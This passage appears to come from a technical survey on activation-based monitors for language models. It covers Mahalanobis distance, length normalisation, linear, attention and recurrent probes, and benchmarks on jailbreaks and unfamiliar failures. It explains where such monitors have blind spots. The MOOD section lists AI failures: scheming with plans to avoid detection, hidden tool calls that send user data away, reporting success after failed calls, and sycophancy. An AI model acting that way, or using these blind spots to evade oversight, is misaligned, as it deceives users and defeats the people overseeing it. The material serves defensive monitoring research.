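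Müller and Hein compared simulated and real vector lengths for SwinV2-B, an image classifier whose activations have 1,024 coordinates. The simulated lengths hardly varied, while the real ones varied widely between and within classes. The real lengths also had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. Along a random direction, a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 51%. Normalising the vectors reduced this difference to about 35%.

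Classes with long, widely spread activations inflate the shared covariance matrix, which reduces the measured distance between a short activation and the class means and can make that activation look normal. To test this effect, Müller and Hein changed only the lengths of activations from unfamiliar photographs. The detector caught every photograph when they doubled the lengths, but missed every one when they halved them, and still did when they shrank the activations to zero.

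Even the zero vector can pass under this formula. A normal activation varies in all 1,024 directions, so its squared distance from its class mean averages about 1,024. The squared distance from zero to a class mean m_k is m_kᵀS⁻¹m_k, which can be much smaller than that if m_k is short compared with the inflated spread.

Length alone was also an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity. In many of the classifiers, unfamiliar natural photographs tended to have longer activations than familiar ones, whereas the flat-coloured pictures mentioned earlier had shorter ones.

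### What normalising gained in image models

*Mahalanobis++* divides each activation by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 classifiers with five sets of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that were also accepted. For an anomaly monitor, this is the miss rate when 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm. Müller and Hein call it the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate because they count "normal" as the positive class.

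Normalising reduced the miss rate in 41 of the 44 models and lowered the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. One model's miss rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, and without that model the mean reduction would be 6.6 percentage points instead of 7.6. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a set of photographs that its creators checked to exclude familiar classes, the miss rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Normalising made an especially clear difference on 17 tests with simple artificial images. A detector failed a test if it missed at least 10% of the images. Without normalising, the detector failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 on a SwinV2 model and 14 on a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to text. Normalising reduced the failures to zero on all three models.

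The table gives miss rates in percent before and after normalising for five of the 44 models. The "near" column averages over the two image sets most similar to the familiar images, and the "far" column averages over the other three.

| Model | All five sets | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B-In21k | 41.6 → 26.7 | 69.8 → 46.7 | 22.7 → 13.3 |
| ViT-B16-In21k-augreg | 25.7 → 28.3 | 44.6 → 49.0 | 13.0 → 14.5 |
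| ViT-B16-In21k-augreg2 | 54.2 → 38.2 | 77.4 → 56.8 | 38.7 → 25.8 |
| ResNet50 | 49.5 → 52.0 | 75.5 → 65.4 | 32.2 → 43.0 |
| ResNet101 | 45.9 → 43.5 | 73.1 → 58.7 | 27.7 → 33.4 |

The three models that got worse overall after normalising are ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT-B16-In21k-augreg, and a larger version of that transformer. "Augreg" refers to a training recipe that combines altered copies of images with penalties against overfitting. The two transformers' vectors already had nearly constant lengths, which had no visible correlation with the scores, so normalising had little to correct.

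The augreg2 model started from the same pretrained weights as ViT-B16-In21k-augreg but was fine-tuned with different settings. Its vector lengths varied widely, and normalising them helped a lot. Fine-tuning can change whether normalising helps, so the comparison is worth repeating whenever a developer updates the monitored model.

Normalising helped both ResNets with near images and hurt both with far ones, so length probably carried useful information about the far images in these models. ResNet101 still improved modestly overall, and a builder who looked only at that figure would miss the loss on far images.

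A separate ImageNet experiment in *MahaVar* (2026) also favours normalising. The paper's detector adds a term to the Mahalanobis score, based on how much an image's distances to the different classes vary. This detector did worse than *Mahalanobis++* without normalisation, but normalising gave it the best average result in the comparison.

### Keeping some of the length

Normalising doesn't have to be all or nothing. Janiak and colleagues rescale each activation z to

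z / |z|^β

Dividing an activation z by |z|^β keeps its direction and changes its length from |z| to |z|^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every length becomes one. With β = 0.5, two activations whose lengths differ by a factor of four then differ by a factor of two. A negative β exaggerates differences in length, and β = 2 makes the longest activation the shortest.

Janiak and colleagues choose β using only normal images. For each value on a grid from −2 to 2, they rescale the activations and compute two quantities:

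- The local dimension m estimates how many directions the data spread into around a typical point. It comes from how quickly distances grow from a point's nearest neighbour to its fiftieth.
- The spectral slope s describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances.

They then plot the product m|s| against β and look for a peak or trough away from the ends of the grid. They choose the β whose product differs most from the average of the two end values. This rule has empirical support, but no one has proved that the chosen β gives the fewest errors.

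On the twelve image models from the previous section, the chosen β gave an average error rate of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for full normalising. About 70% of this improvement came from two vision transformers. Full normalising had raised their error rates from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen β brought them back to 35.8% and 25.3%. The method therefore helped mostly by not normalising where it did harm. On one of the other models, the chosen β was 1.3 points worse than full normalising.

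The best β varied widely between models and between sets of unfamiliar images. To explain this, Janiak and colleagues write the squared Mahalanobis distance as the squared Euclidean distance from the mean multiplied by a factor that depends on the direction of the deviation. In normal images, these two factors usually offset each other, because large deviations tend to lie along high-variance directions, where the second factor is small. Changing β alters both factors. As β rose, normal scores became more variable in a vision transformer but less variable in BEiTv2 and CLIP models.

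To use the method on a chat model, the builder would need a replacement for class labels, because the slope s describes variation within classes. Topics or automatic clusters could be used instead, but the results on image models don't show whether the rule would still work.

### What normalising discards

Normalising activations makes Mahalanobis distance ignore length, as cosine distance does. In the three-coordinate model, activation C was ten standard deviations from the mean before normalising, but afterwards the distance can no longer separate the two. It also cannot separate a harmful activation from a normal one if they differ only in length.

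Normalising can also hide changes in other coordinates when a rogue coordinate determines the length. Suppose the rogue coordinate averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and another coordinate averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After dividing by the length, the second coordinate averages about 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.005, and nearly all of that variation comes from the rogue coordinate. A change from 5 to 5.5 was five standard deviations before normalising but is only about one afterwards.

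Normalising a vector that includes a rogue coordinate adds noise to the other coordinates. This noise moves thousands of coordinates together, in proportion to their means. Because that movement is along a single direction, a full covariance matrix can correct for much of it, but diagonal Mahalanobis distance can't. To avoid the problem, a monitor can remove the rogue coordinate before normalising and score it separately.

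Subtracting the mean before normalising, rather than after, discards an activation's Euclidean distance from the mean. That distance is the length of the centred activation, so scaling the length to one leaves only the direction of the deviation. *Mahalanobis++* normalises the original activations first and then subtracts the means.

The builder also needs to change the ridge, unless they set it by shrinkage. An activation with 4,096 coordinates and a length of one has an average squared coordinate of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so the average variance can't be higher. A ridge of 0.01, which might be small for raw activations, would be at least 40 times the average variance.

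### Evidence from language models

Few published tests apply length-normalised Mahalanobis distance to language model activations. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models averages token vectors from the second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the result. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes an earlier detector that uses the same two steps. Neither description includes normalising the length. The gains from normalising in image classifiers were found at the layer just before classification, in models with a thousand labelled classes, and may not carry over to the middle layers of a chat model.

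Some evidence suggests that length carries information in language models, including the correlation of 0.75 that Li and colleagues found between length and harmful answers in Gemma 3. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) compares three types of hallucination, or false output. In one type, which the study associates with unfamiliar combinations of ideas, activations were about 3.5% shorter than in another. The difference had the same sign in 19 of 20 runs but was statistically significant in only 4. This is weak evidence because it comes from just 15 prompts, although measures based on direction did no better.

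Length can also differ in its spread instead of its average. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports these lengths for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Type of answer | Average length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1,636 | 89 |
| Correct answer | 1,665 | 312 |
| Wrong answer | 1,627 | 184 |

A monitor that flags unusual lengths would hardly ever flag a refusal, because refusals have typical lengths. Even a classifier trained to recognise refusals would gain little from length. If the lengths follow bell curves, a length of 1,636 is only about 3.5 times as likely for a refusal as for a correct answer.

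A tight group can also mislead a distance score more generally. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested language models of up to four billion parameters with nine features that describe how activations change from layer to layer. On one set of hateful posts, a linear classifier using these features had an AUROC of 0.644, but distance from normal posts had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than guessing. The average squared distance of a group from the normal mean has two parts:

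average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

With nine features, normal examples have an average squared distance of about 9. A harmful group whose centre is one standard deviation away, but whose members have half the standard deviation in each feature, averages 1 + 9/4 = 3.25, so its members usually look more normal than the normal examples. In Saghir's data, the hateful posts had a more distant centre and a smaller spread.

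Text length is another possible confounder. If token vectors are independent, with a mean of zero and a length of one, the average of 4 tokens has a length of about 0.5 and the average of 100 has a length of about 0.1. Real tokens share a common direction, so the effect is smaller, but the length of a pooled activation can still partly reflect the number of tokens. Saghir found that one detection score based on internal states had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam messages, but only 0.530 when the spam and normal messages were of similar length. An apparent benefit from keeping vector length also needs to be tested on texts of similar length.

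### Testing the choice on the monitored model

A builder can use normal data alone to check how length affects the detector. After removing the tokens with massive activations, they can compare the lengths at the chosen layer with lengths simulated from the fitted Gaussian, then plot length against the detector's score for held-out examples. If the score doesn't change with length, as in the augreg transformers, normalising probably won't help much. If long activations consistently score higher, length is influencing which examples trigger the alarm.

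If there are any harmful examples, they show whether length's influence on the score is useful. Length is a signal if the harmful examples cluster at one end of the plot. If they have the same range of lengths as the normal ones, length mostly adds noise to the score.

The next step is to fit the detector with and without normalising, choosing the ridge and threshold separately for each version. The builder can then compare recall at the same false positive rate, on texts of similar length. It's best to compare recall for each kind of harm separately, because of losses like those in the two ResNets.

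A builder who has no harmful examples can run a weaker test by checking how evenly false alarms are spread across classes. They would be spread evenly if the covariance matrix fitted every class equally well. In SwinV2-B, false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalising and 728 afterwards. For a chat monitor, the builder could count topics instead of classes. A more even spread suggests a better fit to normal use, but it doesn't show that the detector catches more harm.

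If normalising helps, the builder can still keep length as a separate score. Adding length to the activation as one more coordinate wouldn't work well, because the normal variation in thousands of other coordinates would outweigh any change in length.

The separate length score should flag vectors that are too short as well as too long. To keep false alarms to 5%, the builder could allow 4% for direction and 1% for length, split evenly between short and long vectors. Lengths often have heavy tails, so basing the length limits on the observed lengths of held-out normal examples is safer than basing them on a standard deviation.

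## Measures learned from labels

The detectors in the last two sections are trained only on normal use, so they have no information about which unusual directions are related to harm. Labelled examples of harm supply that information. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a linear probe trained with such labels caught far more harm than a single Mahalanobis distance did. But a probe responds only to the differences between its two groups of training examples, and some of those differences may be unrelated to harm.

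### A distance along one direction

If w is a direction of length one, a linear probe puts two activations x and y at a distance of

|w·(x − y)|

The distance a probe measures is an extreme case of a more general distance, |L(x − y)|, where L is a matrix. Setting L to the identity matrix gives Euclidean distance, and setting it to Σ^(−1/2) gives Mahalanobis distance. In a probe, L has a single row, w. Any change to an activation that L maps to zero does not affect the distance. If activations have 5,120 coordinates, changes along 5,119 independent directions therefore leave a probe's distance unchanged.

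As an earlier section showed, flagging activations that are closer to the harmful centre m_h than to the safe centre m_s by Euclidean distance amounts to using a probe whose direction is the difference of means, δ = m_h − m_s. The same subtraction works for Mahalanobis distance if both classes share a covariance matrix Σ:

(x − m_s)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m_s) − (x − m_h)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m_h) = 2δᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

The xᵀΣ⁻¹x terms cancel, leaving a probe with direction w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ describes the spread within each class. This is Fisher's direction, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

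A probe separates the classes well if the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread of scores within each class. The signal-to-noise ratio measures this:

SNR(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares one random score from each class, and the difference between them has twice the variance of one score. Fisher's direction gives the highest possible SNR, which equals the Mahalanobis distance between the two centres.

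Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and that the harmful average is higher by 5 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second:

| Probe | Direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | SNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (5, 1) | 26 | 50.0 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
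| Fisher's direction | (0.05, 1) | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.79 |

The difference of means gives most weight to the first coordinate, where the gap between the means is largest but the noise is even larger. Ignoring that coordinate would work better. Fisher's direction gives it a small weight, which works slightly better than ignoring it.

Fisher's direction requires an inverse covariance matrix, so it has the same estimation problems as the Mahalanobis detector. Adding a ridge r gives w = (Σ + rI)⁻¹δ, whose direction approaches that of the difference of means as r grows. In the example, a ridge of 100 lowers the SNR from 1.12 to 0.54. Most builders instead use logistic regression, which fits w to predict the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. It finds Fisher's direction if there is enough data and the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. A very strong penalty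 pushes it towards the difference of means.

The difference of means needs very little data. The detector in Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* uses the difference between activations for two short dialogues. The assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The detector worked well on a model trained to write vulnerable code in certain situations. Anthropic leaves open whether it would work on deception that arises without such training.

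### Predicting where a probe will work

Ying and colleagues' covariance-weighted cosine, described earlier, predicts a probe's AUROC on a new task much better than the plain cosine does. The 24 datasets they used covered truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. A few involved a model deceiving someone, but none involved harmful requests.

Mahalanobis distance weights points by the inverse of the covariance, whereas this cosine weights probes by the covariance itself. The reason is that a change of units affects activations and probes in opposite ways. If every value of a coordinate doubles, the probe's weight on it must halve to keep the score the same. Whitening turns an activation x into Σ^(−1/2)x, so it must turn a probe w into Σ^(1/2)w:

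(Σ^(1/2)w)·(Σ^(−1/2)x) = w·x

The dot product of two whitened activations therefore contains Σ⁻¹, while the dot product of two whitened probes contains Σ.

Ying and colleagues also explain why a probe's AUROC on the new task rises almost in a straight line with the weighted cosine. Let s be the old probe's SNR on the new task. If the new task's two classes are far apart, the weighted cosine between the old probe and Fisher's direction for the new task is close to s/√(4 + s²), and the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both curves flatten as s grows, and the two effects nearly cancel:

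| SNR on the new task | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Several changes weaken the relationship between the weighted cosine and the AUROC. The covariance has to be computed from both classes together, so that it includes the gap between them. Using only the spread within classes lowered r² from 0.98 to 0.83. Using a difference of means as the reference probe for the new task lowered it to 0.79. Ignoring correlations between coordinates lowered it to 0.44, and to 0.002 on the general language tasks. In simulations, r² fell to 0.67 when the classes were close together and to 0.84 when one class was much rarer than the other. A monitor's builder can fix the imbalance by sampling equal numbers of harmful and safe examples, but can't do much about harm that barely changes the activations.

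The theory assumes that the classes are far apart, and Ying and colleagues report that their centres are from 22 to more than 2,700 standard deviations apart. These figures are probably inflated. For the largest model, each covariance estimate used fewer examples than the model has coordinates, which makes some variances look far too small. The measured r² is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

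Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, reject the plain cosine for a different reason, which is that the angles between a language model's token vectors are partly arbitrary, as in the earlier example of films and viewers. The model gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x and γ(y) is a learned vector for the token. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the activations by the inverse of its transpose leaves every probability unchanged, though it can change the angles between token vectors.

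Park and colleagues settle on one geometry by defining a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as male–female and English–French, are at right angles. In practice, they obtain it by whitening with the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. The same inner product converts a direction for measuring a concept into one for steering the model towards it.

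The causal inner product needs no labels, but it uses one matrix for the whole model. Ying and colleagues instead estimate a new covariance from the activations for each task. The causal inner product is also hard to apply to harm because, according to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the original method works only for two-sided concepts that can be expressed by pairs of single tokens, such as "king" and "queen". A critical reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, finds that the reported right angles occur practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so right angles are weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

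### Comparing distances to safe and harmful examples

A contrastive score subtracts an activation's distance to harmful examples from its distance to safe ones. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a version that averages the activations of each class to get a prototype, then uses cosine distance. If x̂, p_s and p_h are the activation and the two prototypes, all scaled to length one, the score is

(1 − x̂·p_s) − (1 − x̂·p_h) = x̂·(p_h − p_s)

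At each layer, this is therefore a linear probe on the normalised activation. It has the same blind spots as other linear probes and also ignores the activation's length. Using several prototypes or nearest neighbours makes the boundary more flexible. For example, *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compares an activation's average cosine distance to its nearest safe neighbours with its average cosine distance to its nearest unsafe neighbours.

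Contrastive scores can be badly wrong for activations that are far from both classes. Suppose each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, with the safe centre at (0, 0) and the harmful centre at (4, 0). An activation at (−1, 50) has a squared distance of 2,501 to the safe centre and 2,525 to the harmful one, so its score, the first minus the second, is −24. The safe centre itself scores −16. Because lower scores mean safer, the monitor would rate an activation 50 standard deviations from normal use as safer than the safe centre.

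*AdaptiveGuard* avoids this by using the smaller of the Mahalanobis distances to the safe and unsafe centres, instead of the difference between them. It would flag the activation at (−1, 50), which is far from both centres. But it would not flag an activation at the unsafe centre, where the smaller distance is zero. It relies on a separate classifier for familiar kinds of harm.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one Mahalanobis distance from another but gives each class its own covariance matrix. The squared terms then don't cancel, so the boundary is curved. Activations far from both classes tend to count as closer to the class that varies more, so whether the monitor flags them may depend on how varied the builder's two sets of examples are.

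Jailbreak activations may resemble those of harmless prompts at some layers or token positions and those of harmful prompts at others. Liu and colleagues found that activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often lay among those for harmless prompts, then moved towards the harmful ones as the model wrote its answer. This shift was almost immediate in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that, as the model read the prompt, jailbreak prompts were closer to malicious prompts in early layers but moved towards benign ones in deeper layers. A contrastive score taken at one deep layer at the end of the prompt could miss these jailbreaks.

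*TrajGuard* tracks eight layers during the answer and raises an alarm when a smoothed, distance-based score stays high for three tokens in a row. The monitored model then judges the text. Against 12 types of jailbreak on four models, the system's average defence rate was 95%, with fewer than 1.5% false positives. These figures include the model's judgement, so they don't measure how well the distances work alone.

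### Learning the distance itself

Metric learning uses labels to fit the whole distance. The builder trains a matrix L, or a neural network in its place, so that examples with the same label end up close together and examples with different labels end up far apart. A common training objective is triplet loss, which *Protocode* (2025) describes. It takes an example a, another example p with the same label, and an example n with a different label:

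loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin)

If the margin is 0.5, p is 0.3 from a, and n is 0.6 from a, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once n is at least 0.5 further from a than p is.

*SALLIE* also describes an earlier detector, RCS, that applies this idea to activations. For each layer, RCS trains a small network to reduce the activation to 256 numbers, using a loss that separates harmless from malicious prompts. It then looks for nearest neighbours in the smaller space. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses a triplet loss to train the language model's own activations, as a defence rather than a monitor.

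*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) measures how much a learned distance helps. Its detector reads text with a separate sentence encoder, divides harmful and harmless examples into clusters, and compares a new text's cosine distances to the nearest centre of each kind. Training the encoder to separate the two classes raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four test sets. Because the encoder is separate, the results may not carry over to a chat model's activations.

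With the same trained encoder, this detector's AUROC was within 0.017 of a linear classifier's on all four. The choice between prototypes and a classifier therefore mattered much less than training the encoder. When Qiu and Li trained on one dataset and tested on another, prototypes did better by an average of only 1.6 points.

A learned distance can also create new blind spots. Training brings the harmless examples close together by removing differences between them. If a new kind of harm differs from normal use in one of those ways, the trained network may no longer show that difference.

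### Probes for long conversations

Probes are appealing partly because they take little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. But harm in a conversation may depend on several messages, so the larger companies' monitors also combine information across tokens.

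An attention probe turns each token's activation into a smaller vector y_t, then takes a weighted average of the token scores v·y_t. The weight of a token is

exp(q·y_t) / (exp(q·y_1) + exp(q·y_2) + ...)

where training sets both q and v. A recurrent probe keeps a running memory instead. In the minGRU design, the memory after token t is

s_t = (1 − g_t)s_(t−1) + g_t c_t

where c_t is new content from the current token and g_t, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old memory it replaces. A harmful request can therefore affect the scores of much later tokens.

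Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini on kinds of data that were absent from training or validation. They trained on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, chose thresholds using only short prompts, and also tested on jailbreaks and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. For each design they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the best on validation data. The first four columns of the table show the percentage of attacks missed, and the last shows false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity:

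| Detector | Plain | Multi-turn | Jailbreaks | Rewritten | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.3 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 19.7 |

The two linear probes have the same form and training method, and differ only in how they combine token scores. Switching from the mean to the highest moving average cut missed jailbreaks from 70.5% to 3.0%, so mean pooling was probably the main reason for those misses. But it also raised false alarms from 8% to 75%. (All the rates in the last column are multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from only 61 conversations.)

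The selected probe, which applies attention within windows of ten tokens, was better than the mean-pooled linear probe on every kind of attack. It still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

Training data can make up for a weaker design. A plain attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data lowered the miss rate to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

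Alfano and colleagues built Iris Cyber Probe, a monitor that uses a recurrent probe with about 350,000 parameters. At each token it normalises Beam's activation, reduces it from 5,120 numbers to 64 features and updates a minGRU memory. Normalisation discards the activation's length, and because of the reduction to 64 features, at least 5,056 independent directions of the normalised activation can't affect the score.

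The training data consisted of about a million labelled chunks from conversations with coding agents, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model assigned the labels by working through a series of policy questions. The table gives results at thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. "Token by token" is a small neural network with no memory, and Kimi K3 is a language model that reads the text:

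| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Token by token | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Iris was much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful parts of a conversation, but only slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any. An operator who wants to interrupt the model mid-task needs to find the harmful parts, while one who reviews flagged conversations afterwards mainly needs to know which conversations contain them.

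Iris flagged 21% of harmless chunks in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. Its memory may keep scores high after a harmful request. Alfano and colleagues checked some of the flagged chunks by hand and many seemed harmful, so some of the "harmless" labels were probably wrong.

Several tests used different types of data. Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. In another test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by an automated attacker that had succeeded on 8.27% of its attempts against Beam. The share that succeeded without Iris flagging them fell to 0.56%. The attacker had no feedback from Iris, so this doesn't show how well the monitor would work against someone trying to evade it. At low false positive rates, all three language models in the comparison outperformed Iris on isolated requests.

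The source of the training data made a larger difference. Alfano and colleagues trained one version only on conversations from their own automated attacks and another on a mixture that included data from deployment and outside vendors. They scored both with a form of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still guessing:

| Training data | Test on own automated attacks | Test on deployment and vendor data |
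|---|---|---|
| Own automated attacks only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixture | 0.930 | 0.836 |

A builder who tested only on new examples from the same source would have chosen the first version. Switching from simulated to working software tools had a far smaller effect, lowering the score by 0.012. False alarm rates also depended on the source. At the same thresholds, the final monitor flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from the automated attacks, but about 19% of those from one vendor (standard error nearly 9 points).

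### Shortcuts and unfamiliar harms

Fisher's direction uses every difference between the two classes, including differences unrelated to harm. Suppose harm raises one coordinate by 1, and the harmful training examples also share a format that raises another coordinate by 10. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. Fisher's direction is then (1, 10), with an SNR of about 10 and an almost perfect AUROC on similar data. If harmful and harmless requests in real use have the same format, its AUROC falls to 0.53. If only the harmless requests have the format that raises the second coordinate, its AUROC is close to 0. A probe using only the first coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.76 in all three cases.

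*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern. Probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Some accuracies were near zero, much worse than guessing would achieve on balanced data. The paper attributes these drops to the probes having learned superficial patterns.

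Shortcuts in the training data, such as particular words or the length of a prompt template, can also affect the choice of layer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) checks whether probes respond to these shortcuts. It also compares choosing a layer by AUROC on the training data with choosing one by performance on new templates. Choosing by training AUROC may favour a layer where the shortcut is easiest to read.

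Collecting more varied examples of harm helps, but such examples may not exist. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one to ten harmful examples to train probes to detect spam and dishonesty. Including many harmless examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Generating extra harmful examples with a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but generating too many made the probes worse.

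A later version of the study, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), notes that some of the generated spam messages were very similar and warns that spam is an easy concept for current models. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends another way to use scarce labels when enough compute is available, which is to give the model a task-specific prompt before reading its activations.

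None of these methods trains a probe to respond to a kind of harm that nobody has labelled. Suppose a new kind of harm shifts a whitened activation with 4,096 coordinates by 20 standard deviations, in a direction unrelated to the probe's. The cosine between two such directions is typically around 0.016 in size, so the probe's SNR is only about 0.3 and its AUROC is about 0.59, even if the sign is favourable. A Mahalanobis detector with an accurate covariance matrix would catch more than 99% of these cases at a 5% false positive rate. But if the shift were only five standard deviations, the Mahalanobis detector would also miss most cases because of dilution, and a new probe trained on labelled examples of that harm would do much better than either.

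## Testing what a fitted monitor misses

A builder can tell from a distance measure's formula which changes to an activation it ignores, but not whether any real harm shows up only as such changes. To find out, the builder has to test the fitted monitor on kinds of harm that weren't used to build it.

### A test protocol

A useful test has five steps:

1. Hold out whole kinds of failure, not just individual examples. To test a monitor on jailbreaks, the builder keeps every jailbreak out of the data for fitting it, choosing its layer and tuning its settings.
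2. Set the threshold on normal data, at a false positive rate the operator can afford, and leave it there.
3. Report recall for each kind of failure. An average of 45% could mean 90% on one kind and 0% on another.
4. Run the monitor on harmless but unusual data, and report how much of it the monitor flags.
5. Give every measure the same activations, from the same layer and with the same pooling, so that any difference in recall comes from the measure.

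Inputs meant to be unfamiliar must be left out of both the classifier's training data and the detectors' reference set, and this step is easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested whether detectors would recognise memos as unfamiliar documents, but the document classifier had trained on memos and the detectors' reference set still contained them. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.555, which rose to 0.937 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier. The first score was low because of a fault in the test, since the detector had been right to treat memos as normal.

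The same could happen to a chat monitor if its "normal" traffic contained unnoticed jailbreaks. With a linear probe, the error is in the opposite direction, because labelled jailbreaks in the training data inflate its measured recall on jailbreaks.

A builder can check for this kind of leak by removing the suspected class from the reference set and refitting only the detector. Balachandran tried this on 20 deliberately contaminated tests of image classifiers. The better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class in the reference set, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it.

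### The MOOD benchmark

Holding out a kind of failure is difficult with existing guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Their developers have already trained them on most known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, get around this by training their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), then tests them on seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out:

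- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example in code.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant calls a function that doesn't exist, or reports success after a call has failed.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant does something like emailing the user's data to a third party without mentioning it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.
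- **Scheming:** the assistant's reasoning contains a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

In the first four, the prompts are unlike those in the training set. In the other three, only the responses are.

To check whether the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the data for each one. In the guard models' training set, it flagged less than 1% of conversations for four of the seven failures, and 7.8% for controlling. They attribute most matches to mistakes by the language model. If some are real, the high recall on controlling comes partly from training on examples of that failure.

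They set each threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations similar to the training data. They then tested whether two anomaly detectors could improve the guard model. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's final-layer activation at the last token, fitted on safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations predicts the new one. The combined score is

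guard score + λ × anomaly score

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing it takes labelled harm, but none of the held-out kinds. These are the recall figures for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
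| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
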